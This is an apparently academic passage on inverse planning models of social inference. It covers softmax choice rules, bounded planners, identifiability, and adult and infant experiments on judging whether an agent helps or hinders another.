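Softmax makes worse mistakes rarer and treats each choice as independent. It also makes the relative probability of two actions depend only on their own values, whatever else is available. Pitis shows that softmax is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms including this property. A rule that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random lacks the property, because adding a useless option changes the relative probabilities of the others. Pitis regards softmax as uniquely justified where the property is appropriate, for example when the actions are independent.

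Actions in a maze are often near-duplicates. In the worked example with β = 2, observing one "clear" action gave helping a probability of 0.76. Suppose the actor could have cleared the path equally well by pushing the boulder left or right, and the observer lists these as separate actions. An indifferent actor now has two ways to clear the path by mistake, so the probability of helping drops to 0.69, even though nothing about the actor has changed.

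The independence assumption fails more often. An actor will repeat the same mistake if it has a false belief about the maze or a habit, such as pushing every boulder it passes. In the worked example, each "clear" adds 1.22 to the log-odds of helping against indifference, so ten of them give odds of about 200,000 to 1, but if one habit produced all ten, the observer learned almost nothing new from the last nine.

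Plans that an actor abandons midway cause a different problem. An actor may walk most of the way to a boulder, realize it can't move the boulder, and turn back. A softmax model can only represent the walk back as a series of separate slips or as evidence for another goal, when the actor actually made one planning mistake and then corrected it.

### A helper who looks like a hinderer

Short-sighted planning can reverse the inference altogether. Suppose the actor has a key that works only once, and the recipient wants to reach some flowers. There is one flower in a nearby room and a whole bed of them in a distant room. The actor can use the key on either door or leave it for the recipient, who will then open the distant room for itself:

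| Action | Recipient's gain this turn | Recipient's total gain | Cost to the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the near room | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leave the key | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Open the far room | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

A helper that looks only one turn ahead prefers to open the near room, since neither of the other actions brings the recipient anything this turn. With ρ = 1 and β = 2, it opens the near room 67 per cent of the time. A helper that plans to the end would open it about twice in a thousand turns, because doing so uses up the key and keeps the recipient from the better flowers. Opening the near room is the best action for a hinderer that plans ahead.

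An observer sees the actor open the near room. The posterior depends on how far ahead the observer thinks the actor was planning:

| Assumption about the actor | Help | Indifferent | Hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans to the end | under 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| It looks one turn ahead | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

If the observer assumes the actor is far-sighted, changing β can't correct the inference. Opening the near room is the worst action for a far-sighted helper and the best for a far-sighted hinderer, so hindering remains more probable than helping at every β above zero. Repetition strengthens the error, since at β = 2 each further case multiplies the odds of hindering against helping by about 525. The observer would do better to watch the actor where the immediate and eventual effects agree, because near-sighted and far-sighted helpers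 would then choose the same action, and neither kind of hinderer would.

### Observers that model the actor's errors

Chan and colleagues studied what happens when the observer assumes softmax but the actor errs in another way. They represented each bias as a change to one part of the value iteration equations. An optimistic agent inflates the transition probabilities T for good outcomes, a loss-averse agent distorts the reward R, and a short-sighted agent lowers the discount factor γ or plans only a few steps ahead. They simulated these agents in 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and had an observer infer the true reward from 64 candidates after 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored the observer by the probability it assigned to the true reward.

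An observer that assumed softmax with β = 10 did far worse than one with the right model of the agent's bias. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the agent's behaviour and keep its prior. In one grid example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because a larger one is beyond its horizon, and the softmax observer infers that the agent doesn't much value the larger one.

The observer often did better than one that assumed softmax if it knew the type of bias, even when it had the degree of bias wrong. It also did better than the softmax observer when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed horizon.

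A biased agent could reveal more than a rational one if the observer modelled the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly regardless of how much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer recovered about half of the available information from them, but it was given the number of steps they planned ahead.

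These results are strong evidence against using a high β by default, but weaker evidence against softmax itself. A softmax model with β = 10 assigns mistakes a low probability, and Chan and colleagues didn't compare the biased models with a softmax observer whose β had been fitted to the agent. Ghosal and colleagues later made that comparison and found that fitting β recovered much of the loss for some biases but none of it for optimism. Both studies relied mainly on simulated agents, and neither studied social goals.

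Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the agent makes mistakes in planning rather than in choosing individual actions. Their agent searches for a plan, stops after examining a random number of states, and heads for the most promising state it has found. It plans again when it reaches the end of that partial plan or something unexpected happens. It can therefore follow a bad plan for many steps, double back, or get stuck permanently. The observer uses sequential Monte Carlo to track the agent's goal and plan, and extends a guessed plan only when the observed actions continue past its end.

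In one task, agents collect keys to unlock doors and reach one of three gems. An agent that needs two keys for the blue gem uses its only key on the first door and can't go on. The observer still infers that it wanted the blue gem, since opening that door makes sense as part of a short-sighted plan.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals in ten such paths, six of which involved detours or failure. The new observer's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax observer. On a path where the agent turned back for a second key, people's inferences changed, as did the new observer's. The softmax observer still favoured the wrong gem, because softmax makes undoing earlier steps fairly probable.

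They also measured accuracy on four tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the path:

| Task | Candidate goals | Limited planner | Softmax | Softmax with advance access to the paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Detecting attacks on servers | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

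The low scores for ordinary softmax mostly reflect computing limits. In the gem and server tasks it scored no better than guessing, because it could not compute the action values in the time allowed. The last column shows a version that concentrated its computation on the states in the observed paths, which an observer watching events unfold couldn't do. This version ranked the true goal first more often than the limited planner did in every task, although it gave that goal a lower probability in three of the four tasks.

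The accuracy results therefore show mainly that planning as the agent goes along greatly reduces computation. The comparison with people is better evidence about errors, but it comes from a small pilot in which β was set to 1 rather than fitted. On real people's paths, the limited planner also ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of cases with gems and 73 per cent with blocks.

Softmax remains adequate for actors who make few systematic mistakes. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used it to infer from short written descriptions which trophy a game-show contestant wanted. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.93. The contestants' moves were mostly sensible, and Ying and colleagues note that the model covers only non-systematic departures from the best plan.

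Two recent papers model particular sources of error in more detail. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory, and infers both the agent's changing beliefs and the features of its memory. The method assumes that agent and observer both know how the world works, and the paper expresses doubt that its memory model would capture a sophisticated agent. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) keeps softmax but uses it twice, with one inverse temperature for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out. This suits a helper that picks the right boulder and then pushes it clumsily. With a single β, the clumsy pushing would also weaken the evidence from its choice of boulder.

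### Reporting the result

An observer should report the inference over a range of β and say where the most probable goal changes. For the action sequence "clear, clear, block", the most probable goal is helping below β = 1.47 and indifference above it. The report should also give the rewards and costs, because this threshold depends on their scale.

The range of inverse temperatures should reflect what the observer knows about the actor. The calibration with 25 choices gave an interval from 0.8 to 3.2, which includes the changeover at 1.47, so the observer can't yet tell whether this actor is helping or indifferent. If the estimate stayed at 2, it would take about 130 choices to raise the bottom of the interval above the changeover.

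A second check is to compare the probability of the observed actions under the leading goal with their probability under random choice. Even at β = 2, the sequence "clear, clear, block" has a probability of 0.0095 under indifference and 0.037 under random choice, so either β is too high or the true goal is missing from the list.

Neither check would catch the mistake about the key, because hindering leads helping at every β and explains the action very well. The observer would have to repeat the inference with a shorter planning horizon, and report that the actor looks hostile if it was thinking ahead and helpful if it wasn't.

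## Do people infer help and hindrance in this way?

People may reason quite differently from this method, even when it is applied correctly. Psychologists test this by comparing people's judgements about an agent's behaviour with a model's output for the same behaviour. For helping and hindering, the most direct comparison is the maze experiment by Ullman and colleagues.

### Adults watching a maze

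Twenty adults watched pairs of agents move around a maze that held a flower and a tree. There were 24 scenarios, each 16 frames long, and 12 of them included a boulder. Ullman and colleagues also cut each scenario off at three earlier points, chosen to fall before and after the moves that should reveal the agents' goals, which made 96 clips in total. After each clip, viewers judged whether the large agent, the actor, was trying to reach the flower, reach the tree, help or hinder. They also chose an object goal for the small agent and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Viewers knew that each clip showed a new pair of agents, so they had no reason to carry over an opinion of the last actor.

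The researchers averaged the choices for each clip, weighted them by confidence, and compared the result with two models. One was the inverse planning model, with β = 2 and equal priors. The rival was a cue-based model that gave each goal a score, a weighted sum of ten visible cues:

- how far the actor had just moved, and how this differed from its previous move
- its distance from the flower and from the tree, and the latest change in each
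- its distance from the recipient, and the latest change
- the recipient's distance from the flower and from the tree

A regression on the viewers' own judgements set the weights. The table gives each model's correlation with those judgements:

| Judgement | Inverse planning | Cue-based model |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
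| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Any social goal against any object goal | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Helping against hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The models are close in the first row, but they differ in which goals they infer well. The cue-based model does slightly better on object goals, presumably because an agent that wants a flower tends to be near it. It also detects fairly well that an actor has some social goal, since such an actor often walks away from both objects. But it couldn't distinguish helping from hindering, and it split its probability about evenly between them on many clips where viewers were sure.

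In one scenario, the actor walks over both objects, so at first it might want either. Then it steps off the second one and into the recipient's way. That single step was strong evidence of hindering for both viewers and the planning model. The cue-based model also shifted toward hindering, but with much less confidence, and eight frames later it still did not clearly favor hindering over helping.

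By the end of the full-length videos, people's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the planning model and at 0.77 with the cues. The same goal was most likely according to both people and the planning model in 23 of the 24 scenarios. In the remaining scenario, hindering and wanting the flower were nearly tied for both.

The disagreements came earlier in the videos. The clearest is in scenario 5, the example above in which the actor pushes the recipient one step towards a nearby flower. People judged the push as help, but the planning model did not classify it that way. A crude cue, such as whether the actor pushed the recipient the way it was already going, gives the same answer as the viewers did, though one scenario is only weak evidence.

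The experiment has other limits. With 20 viewers, the average for a single clip can easily be off by ten percentage points, although this noise affects both models' scores. The four clips from each scenario overlap, so the 96 clips provide less evidence than 96 independent clips would. All of them also take place in one maze. Ullman and colleagues chose the planning model's parameter ranges to suit the animations, which helps its fit. The model used only one value of β, so we can learn little from its good fit about whether viewers expect softmax errors in particular.

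The cue-based model had far more freedom to fit the data than the planning model did. A regression with ten cues and four possible goals normally has 33 adjustable weights. To test whether those weights generalised, Ullman and colleagues fitted them to the scenarios without boulders and applied them to the scenarios with boulders. The correlation with people's judgements dropped to 0.42, and in the other direction it was 0.36. This is the paper's best evidence against the cue-based model. It would be stronger if they had also tested the planning model this way, choosing its parameter ranges on one half of the scenarios and scoring its predictions on the other. The planning model has few parameters to tune, so its correlation would probably have dropped less.

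### A stronger case for visible cues

The rival also had a handicap that had nothing to do with its being visual. Suppose the recipient is heading either for the flower (h = 1) or for the tree (h = −1), and the actor pushes it towards the flower (p = 1) or the tree (p = −1). The push is help when h and p match and hindrance when they differ. A model that adds up separate cues gives helping this score:

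score = a × h + b × p + c

The two cases of help score a + b + c and −a − b + c, and the two cases of hindrance score a − b + c and −a + b + c. Both pairs average c, so no choice of weights can give both cases of help a higher score than both cases of hindrance. The model would need a cue for the relation between the two movements, and the list of ten had none.

The maze also removed information that cue-based accounts rely on. Ullman and colleagues took most of their cues from an existing model of motion, but left out heading, angle and acceleration because these did not apply to their stimuli. Barrett, Todd and colleagues had argued that whole-body motion provides information about intentions, but agents that hop between squares show very little such motion.

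Malik and Isik's graph neural network addresses the first of these complaints. Such a network represents agents and objects as nodes and the relations between them as links, and it updates each node's description using the nodes linked to it. It can therefore learn combinations, such as one agent moving another towards the thing the second agent was approaching. Malik and Isik trained theirs on labelled examples, including the PHASE animations, to classify interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial. It predicted people's judgements of the animations roughly as well as inverse planning did, with no explicit model of goals or of the physical world. It also worked on natural videos, for which somebody would have to specify the states, actions and costs before an inverse planner could be used.

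People judge these scenes in moments, which also favours the visual account. Chen and colleagues accept that inverse planning takes so much computation that researchers have proposed less demanding strategies for social inference.

A defender of inverse planning could reply that the network learned from labelled scenes, so its success shows that the visible relations contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that people use the information in the same way. A network might even learn a shortcut to the answers that planning would give. The two accounts needn't conflict then, since the network would describe a fast way to reach the judgement that a scene supports under inverse planning.

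The categories are also coarser than the goals in the maze. Two agents can be friendly without either helping the other. An actor that blocks a recipient because both want the same tile may look adversarial even though its goal isn't to hinder.

The more testable reply is that, in the experiment with the red and green dots, people's judgements changed when only the gaps in the walls did. An inverse planner handles a new wall by planning again, whereas a network can handle it only if it has learned in training how walls matter. The simpler cue-based model transferred poorly, which suggests that a network won't necessarily learn this. A visual model with rich enough cues could still handle such changes. A harder test for any purely visual account would keep the actor's behaviour the same and change only what the actor knows.

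### The same action with different knowledge

Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, ran a test of this kind on 90 ten-month-olds in three groups of 30. The recipient was a lion puppet behind a wall with two openings. A toy duck sat in front of one opening and a flower in front of the other. Four times, the lion looked at both toys and took the same one, although the toys kept changing places. Doors then blocked the openings, and the lion jumped up and down but couldn't get over the wall.

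Two elephant puppets took turns lifting a door. One always opened the way to the toy the lion had taken before, and the other opened the way to the other toy. Each time, the lion went through and grasped the toy it found. An experimenter who did not know which elephant was which then held up both and recorded which one the infant touched first.

The door-lifting was the same for all three groups, but the first part of the show differed. The first group saw the elephants on stage while the lion chose its toy. The second group saw the lion choose while the elephants were away, so the elephants could not have known which toy it liked. The third group saw the elephants on stage, but the lion had only one toy to take, so taking it was no evidence that the lion preferred it to the other toy.

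Inverse planning predicts that only the first group should see the elephant as helping. Suppose the lion wants the duck nine times out of ten. An elephant that knows this will open the duck's door 90 per cent of the time if it means to help and 10 per cent of the time if it means to hinder, so opening that door favours helping by 9 to 1. An elephant that doesn't know the lion's tastes opens either door half the time, whatever its intentions, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

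The model behind this prediction goes beyond the maze model because each elephant has to infer the lion's preference from what it has seen. Its choice rule is simpler, though, because agents choose actions according to how likely each is to bring about the goal, with no inverse temperature. The experiment therefore tests inverse planning in general, not the softmax rule in particular.

Hamlin and colleagues compared this model with three alternatives. The table gives the percentage of infants that each should lead to choose the elephant that opened the way to the familiar toy, followed by what the infants did:

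| Account | Choice of two toys, elephants present | Choice of two toys, elephants absent | One toy, elephants present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants consider what the elephants know | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Infants ignore what the elephants know | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Infants treat any toy the lion took as its goal | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Infants don't distinguish the elephants | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Observed | 80 (24 of 30) | 47 (14 of 30) | 47 (14 of 30) |

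The second row covers two possibilities. Infants may assume that everyone knows what they themselves know, or they may not think about the elephants' goals and just like whoever gives the lion what it prefers.

Hamlin and colleagues compared the accounts using Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one model by their probability under another. With the percentages in the table, the data favoured the first account over the second by 187 to 1, and over the fourth by 254 to 1. These figures depend on an assumption about how an inferred intention affects the share of infants who reach for a puppet. In a more cautious comparison, an account that predicted a preference could predict any share above half for the preferred puppet. The data then favoured the first account by 5.8 to 1 over the second, 34 to 1 over the third, and 117 to 1 over the fourth.

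The evidence that infants take the elephants' knowledge into account therefore depends on just one group, the infants who never saw the elephants watching. That group's result, 14 out of 30, is compatible with an underlying rate from about 28 to 66 per cent, so a modest preference remains possible. The results exclude another 37 infants who began the study, 21 of them because they became fussy.

The experiment rules out any account based only on the door-lifting. It doesn't rule out every account based on visible events, because what the infants saw beforehand differed between groups. For instance, infants might connect an elephant with the lion's choice only if they had seen both together. But that rule predicts that infants in the third group, where the elephants watched the lion take its only toy, would also prefer one elephant, and they showed no preference. A cue-based account would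 have to add that the lion must have passed over another toy. Its cues would then closely resemble the evidence that the lion has a preference and that the elephants know about it.

### What a missing preference shows

All of this depends on infants reaching for characters they approve of, and the best-known finding that they do has not replicated well. In the original 2007 task, a climber fails to get up a hill, one character pushes it up and another pushes it down. Infants of six and ten months reached for the character that pushed the climber up.

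The largest attempt to repeat this is *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by the ManyBabies network of infant laboratories. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. When the character on the hill was a climber, 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper. When an inanimate object replaced the climber, 55.85 per cent chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

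In an earlier, smaller study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) also found no preference for helpers. They used three-dimensional animations and took detailed advice on procedure from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. That result is weak evidence on its own, because it would not be surprising even if two thirds of infants preferred helpers. The multi-laboratory result is much harder to attribute to chance.

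Even when infants prefer the helper, the reason may not be social. Critics of the hill task argued that infants were drawn to whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. In reply, *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) compared the bouncing with a social cue and reported that the preference depended on the climber gazing towards its goal. A cue-based model could include gaze, since it is as visible as bouncing, but inverse planning explains why it should matter. If the climber isn't looking up the hill, the observer has less evidence that it wants to reach the top, so a push upwards is weaker evidence of help.

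What does a failure to find the preference tell us about inference? Let u be the share of infants who recognise the helper, and q the chance that an infant who recognises it reaches for it. If the rest pick at random, then:

share choosing the helper = u × q + (1 − u) ÷ 2

The share is 50 per cent if no infant recognises the helper (u = 0), and also if every infant does but none has a preference (u = 1, q = 0.5). Results at chance can't distinguish these cases. They do count against the claim that made the task famous, that infants both recognise helpers in this task and favour them.

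The measure of preference may also matter. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found the preference using a scene about a ball and measuring looking instead of reaching. It suggests that looking may be more sensitive, since each infant reaches only once, and that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene.

The multi-laboratory study did not repeat the door-lifting experiment, and a general absence of preferences would not explain why 24 of 30 infants chose the same elephant in one group and 14 of 30 in each of the others. But the result comes from one laboratory, and the experiment uses the same kind of reaching as the hill task. Although it is the most precise infant test of inverse planning for helping, its result deserves moderate confidence at best until somebody repeats it with larger groups.

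### Do children see helping as raising another's utility?

Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Researchers can therefore use looking time to test what infants expect an actor to do, without having to determine whom the infants like.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues used this method to test their utility-based account of helping. Twelve-month-olds first watched a recipient, alone, take the long way round a wall to reach an object. When a second agent was present, that agent cleared a gap and the recipient took the short way. In new scenes, the second agent could choose between two obstacles. Each version of the test had 24 infants.

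In one version, the actor could open a door onto a shorter path or, with the same effort, a door onto a longer one. In the second, it moved either the obstacle in the recipient's way or one that blocked nothing. Infants who expected the actor to save the recipient trouble should have looked longer at the less useful choice. In the first version, infants looked at the less useful choice for 20.8 seconds and the more useful one for 17.8, and the Bayes factor of 0.54 slightly favoured no difference. In the second, they looked at the less useful choice for 15.9 seconds and the more useful one for 16.4, and the Bayes factor of 0.11 favoured no difference over the predicted difference by about nine to one.

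The infants had understood the recipient. In a third version, the actor always cleared the direct path, and the recipient either took it or made a pointless detour. Infants looked at the detour for 17.3 seconds and at the direct route for 10.0, with a Bayes factor of 324. So they expected an agent to pursue its own goal efficiently, but showed no such expectation about an agent serving someone else's goal.

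Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues tentatively conclude that infants of this age struggle with the idea of helping as a goal about another agent's utility. But the infants may instead have been unsure of the actor's goal. In the opening scenes, the actor moved the only obstacle, which is what either a helper or an agent that simply liked moving obstacles would have done. An infant who weighed both explanations properly would therefore have had only a weak expectation about what came next.

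With older children, the researchers could use the word "help". They showed 64 three-year-olds a green character that wanted an apple while two other characters each moved a rock. In one scene, one rock had blocked a shorter path to the apple and the other was irrelevant. Asked who helped, 61 per cent of the children picked the character that had shortened the trip. In another scene, one character opened the shorter path and the other closed it, and 64 per cent picked the one that opened it. Both figures are better than chance, though the first is only just better.

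In the scene with the irrelevant rock, 33 of the 64 children initially answered that both characters had helped. Only four did so when the other character was in the way. Many three-year-olds may at first count any effort made around someone who wants something as "helping", unless it plainly does harm. Practice could explain some of the difference, though, because the scene with the hindering character always came last.

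When the children had to help by choosing a rock to move, they did not reliably choose the one that would save the character more effort. They picked it 59 per cent of the time when there was one apple and 45 per cent when there were two. Either choice let the character get to an apple it couldn't otherwise reach, so a child who cleared the longer path had still helped. The result suggests that three-year-olds don't maximise the recipient's utility, but it leaves open whether they think of help as raising it.

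There are simpler accounts of infants' responses. One is that infants see a helper as an imitator, because in most of the usual scenes, such as two characters pushing up the same hill, the helper partly copies what the recipient was trying to do. But a character that drags a rock aside so that another can walk to an apple isn't copying the other, so imitation is unlikely to explain the three-year-olds' answers.

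### Does helping reveal a kind actor or a close pair?

An observer who infers a positive social weight ρ for an actor still has to decide whether the actor cares about everyone or only about this recipient. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* reports four experiments on this question, each with 52 infants aged 14 or 15 months.

The first experiment began with the earlier example of a helper and a hinderer pushing a boulder on a hill. The recipient then appeared elsewhere, where a wall blocked its path, and each actor in turn moved the wall aside. Infants looked for 20.9 seconds when the former hinderer did this and 17.2 seconds when the former helper did. They seem to have expected the helper to go on helping. The movements were quite different from those on the hill, since the actor approached the wall instead of the recipient and travelled across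 the recipient's path. An account based on motion alone would have trouble explaining why seeing an actor push a boulder uphill should lead infants to expect that actor to move a wall aside.

In the second experiment, a new recipient faced the wall. Infants looked for about the same time whichever actor helped, 19.6 seconds for the earlier helper and 19.4 for the earlier hinderer, and the contrast with the first experiment was statistically reliable. They apparently did not conclude that one actor was kind in general and the other unkind. In the model's terms, they attached ρ to the pair of actor and recipient. This is a sensible conclusion after watching an actor deal with only one recipient. The paper leaves open whether infants would infer a general disposition after seeing an actor help many characters.

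When the former helper had to choose between its old recipient and a new one, infants showed no expectation about which it would help. They may have thought that the helper could care even more about the newcomer. The fourth experiment therefore tested whether infants infer how much a helper cares about each of several recipients. The helper assisted A when A was alone, chose B over A, and chose C over B, three times each. Infants then saw the helper choose between A and C, which they had never seen together. They looked longer when it chose A (8.7 seconds) than when it chose C (7.4 seconds), as they would if they expected it to prefer C.

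Inverse planning with softmax predicts this. If the recipients would gain equally and the helper's effort is the same, then:

P(helps C rather than A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gain × (ρ_C − ρ_A)))

The log-odds depend on the difference in social weight, so they add along the chain. If a helper picks B over A four times out of five, and C over B just as often, it should pick C over A with odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent of the time.

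Infants would also expect the helper to favour C if they used a simpler rule and tracked only how often each recipient got help when present. The helper assisted A on three of the six occasions when A was present, and C on all three occasions when C was present. The paper notes that its results are compatible with accounts in which infants do not compute costs and benefits at all.

The 14-month-olds in these experiments had clear expectations about helpers, while the 12-month-olds in the study of obstacles and doors did not. Age may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. The older infants watched both a helper and a hinderer deal with a recipient, then had to anticipate which of them would help it. The younger infants had to work out which of two actions would help more, and never saw a hinderer for comparison. An infant could manage the first task by expecting the actor that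 had helped the recipient to help it again, without calculating how much effort anyone's actions would take.

### Intimacy and inverse planning

Chen and colleagues put the relationship between two people into an inverse planning model and tested it on 1,554 participants in six experiments. The experiments concern intimacy and do not test whether people can tell help from hindrance. The participants read short stories in which two people decided, for example, whether to share a burrito, and the model treats the pair as a single planner with a shared reward. Besides effort, a joint action carries a cost in discomfort:

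discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes two people to each other, as when they bite from the same burrito. The variable I ranges from 0 for a completely formal relationship to 1 for a completely intimate one, and γ controls how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort.

Suppose, for example, that two people will either bite from the same burrito, with a risk of 2, or fetch a knife, with no risk but some effort. Let β = 2 and γ = 1, and compare an intimate pair (I = 0.9) with a formal one (I = 0.1), equally likely beforehand. If the effort of fetching the knife is 0.5, the intimate pair bites from the same burrito 65 per cent of the time and the formal pair 7 per cent. An observer who sees a pair do this should put the probability that they are intimate at 0.90. If the knife is far away and the effort is 3, even the formal pair bites from the same burrito 92 per cent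 of the time, so the probability of intimacy is only 0.52.

Participants' judgements followed this pattern. Sharing bites suggested a closer relationship, but less so when the two were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. When participants already knew the relationship, they inferred a stronger desire for the food if colleagues shared a bite than if partners did. When the story did not say how far away the cutlery was, participants assumed it was further away if a formal pair had shared bites.

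The model's predictions correlated with average judgements at 0.99 in all three pairs of experiments. Chen and colleagues predicted each story from a model fitted to the others, which is a stricter test than fitting and testing on the same clips. But the correlations use averages across stories, which hides much of the disagreement about any particular story. With weights fitted only to the food stories, the model's predictions also correlated at 0.98 with judgements about new situations, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret. This was almost as high as with weights fitted to those stories.

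The comparison models were versions of the full model with parts removed. The version without discomfort couldn't learn anything about the relationship from what the pair did. The version with only discomfort treated riskier contact as a direct cue to a closer relationship. It got the direction right, but unlike people's conclusions, its conclusion didn't weaken when hunger or a missing knife could explain the bite. That was to be expected, since it had no terms for desire or effort, and a richer cue-based model might do better. The stories also stated the relevant facts in words and gave readers time to think, so they are a poor test of the claim that people see social interactions directly in movement.

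Intimacy is separate from the social weight ρ. Chen and colleagues point out that coworkers can be strongly invested in one another's success while remaining formal. This matters because many useful acts are also intimate. Suppose a stranger could do up the zip on the back of somebody's dress. The help is worth 2 to the wearer, but it would take the stranger 0.5 in effort and cause them 2 in discomfort. Even with ρ = 1, the stranger does better not to help. An observer whose model includes effort but not discomfort would take the lack of help as evidence of indifference.

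## When can the same actions come from different social goals?

A robot pushes a cube of cheese eastwards, away from the two tiles that the cheese might want. Chandra and colleagues generated two lead-ups to this same push. In one, a table blocks the short route to the pink tile and the cheese is going the long way round, so the push helps it. In the other, the cheese is heading straight for the pink tile and the push takes it off course. An observer who sees only the push can't tell whether the robot is helping or hindering. The earlier moves are enough to tell in this example, but in some cases the observer couldn't tell however long they watched.

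### When the actions cannot decide

An action changes the log-odds between two goals only if one goal makes it more probable than the other does. If both goals give every observed action the same probability, the observer ends with the odds they started with. Under softmax, this happens when the action values under the two goals differ by the same amount for every available action:

Q₁(S, A) − Q₂(S, A) = the same constant for every A

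The constant drops out of the softmax rule, so changing the actor's β can't separate the goals either.

The worked example contains such a pair if the actor may be wrong about the recipient. Suppose the recipient wants the flower, and pushing the boulder into the path to the flower opens the way to the tree. A hinderer knows what the recipient wants. A helper wrongly believes that it wants the tree. Their action values are:

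| Actor | Clear | Stay | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinderer that knows the recipient wants the flower | −2.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Helper that thinks the recipient wants the tree | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The helper's values are all higher by 2, so the two actors behave identically at every β. An observer who began by thinking hostility twice as likely as this misunderstanding should still think so after a hundred blocks. (In a real maze, the recipient would keep heading for the flower, and an attentive helper would eventually notice.)

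Research on inverse reinforcement learning has shown the same result more generally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no learning method based on softmax behaviour can separate two reward functions that produce the same softmax policy, even with unlimited data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of ambiguity for an agent that always acts optimally. A constant reward makes any behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and two quite different rewards may both make the observed behaviour optimal. An observer who assumes softmax choice and knows β can resolve the first two, because a constant reward predicts random choice and a larger reward predicts more reliable choice. Knowing β doesn't resolve the third, which is the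 ambiguity that matters for telling helping from hindering.

### Innocent explanations of apparent hindrance

Suppose the actor blocks the path once. With β = 2, equal priors and only helping, indifference and hindering on the list, the probability of hindering is 0.76. But there are at least four innocent explanations:

- **Ignorance:** the actor is the mistaken helper described above.
- **A competing goal:** the actor wants the spot in the path for itself, and occupying it is worth 1.5.
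- **Inability:** the actor is a helper whose pushes go the wrong way one time in five, and it doesn't allow for this when it chooses.
- **A side effect:** the boulder is in the actor's own way, and pushing it into the recipient's path saves the actor a detour worth 1.

Each push still costs the actor 0.5. The table shows what happens when the observer adds each explanation to the list, with equal priors for all the candidates:

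| Explanation added | P(block) under it | P(hindering) after one block | P(explanation) after one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.76 | – |
| Ignorance | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Competing goal | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Inability | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Side effect | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| All four | – | 0.22 | – |

Equal priors give unusual explanations a lot of weight. If the observer gives the misunderstanding a prior of only 5 per cent, the probability of hindering stays at 0.68. But leaving an explanation out gives it a prior of zero, and no later evidence can raise its probability. Comparing the leading goal with random choice won't reveal the omission, because hindering explains the block very well.

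To test for ignorance, the observer can let the actor watch the recipient choose the flower over the tree, then see what the actor does. A helper that now sees its mistake will usually clear the path. Another block favours hindering over helping by 55 to 1. Hamlin and colleagues used the same contrast when they varied what the elephant puppets had seen.

Allowing for false beliefs also improves inferences about what an agent wants. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues had 16 people judge a student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenes. Their full model's predictions correlated with the desire ratings at 0.91. The correlation was only 0.72 for a version in which the student always knew which trucks were on campus, because every wasted trip could then be explained only by his desires.

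As with the contested tile, the observer can tell a competing goal from hostility by checking whether the actor follows when the recipient switches to another goal. To tell a side effect from hostility, the observer can look for a case where the actor has two equally convenient places to put the boulder, only one of which is in the recipient's path. An actor with ρ = 0 chooses each place half the time, while a hinderer more often chooses the one in the path.

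An agent's later actions can show that it was unable to help. A clumsy helper will try to move the boulder back, and it will also make mistakes when nobody else is affected. People seem to judge what such an agent intended separately from what it achieved. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, give the example of a child who means to help with the shopping but slows a parent down. They showed people 30 scenes in which a blue agent moved boxes near a red agent that was trying to reach a star in time. Separate groups of 50 judged what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, and how responsible blue was for the outcome. An inverse planning model predicted the intention judgements well (r = 0.93). Responsibility judgements depended on both blue's intention and the difference blue made. When blue tried to help and red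 still failed, people did not hold blue very responsible.

### Selfish explanations of apparent help

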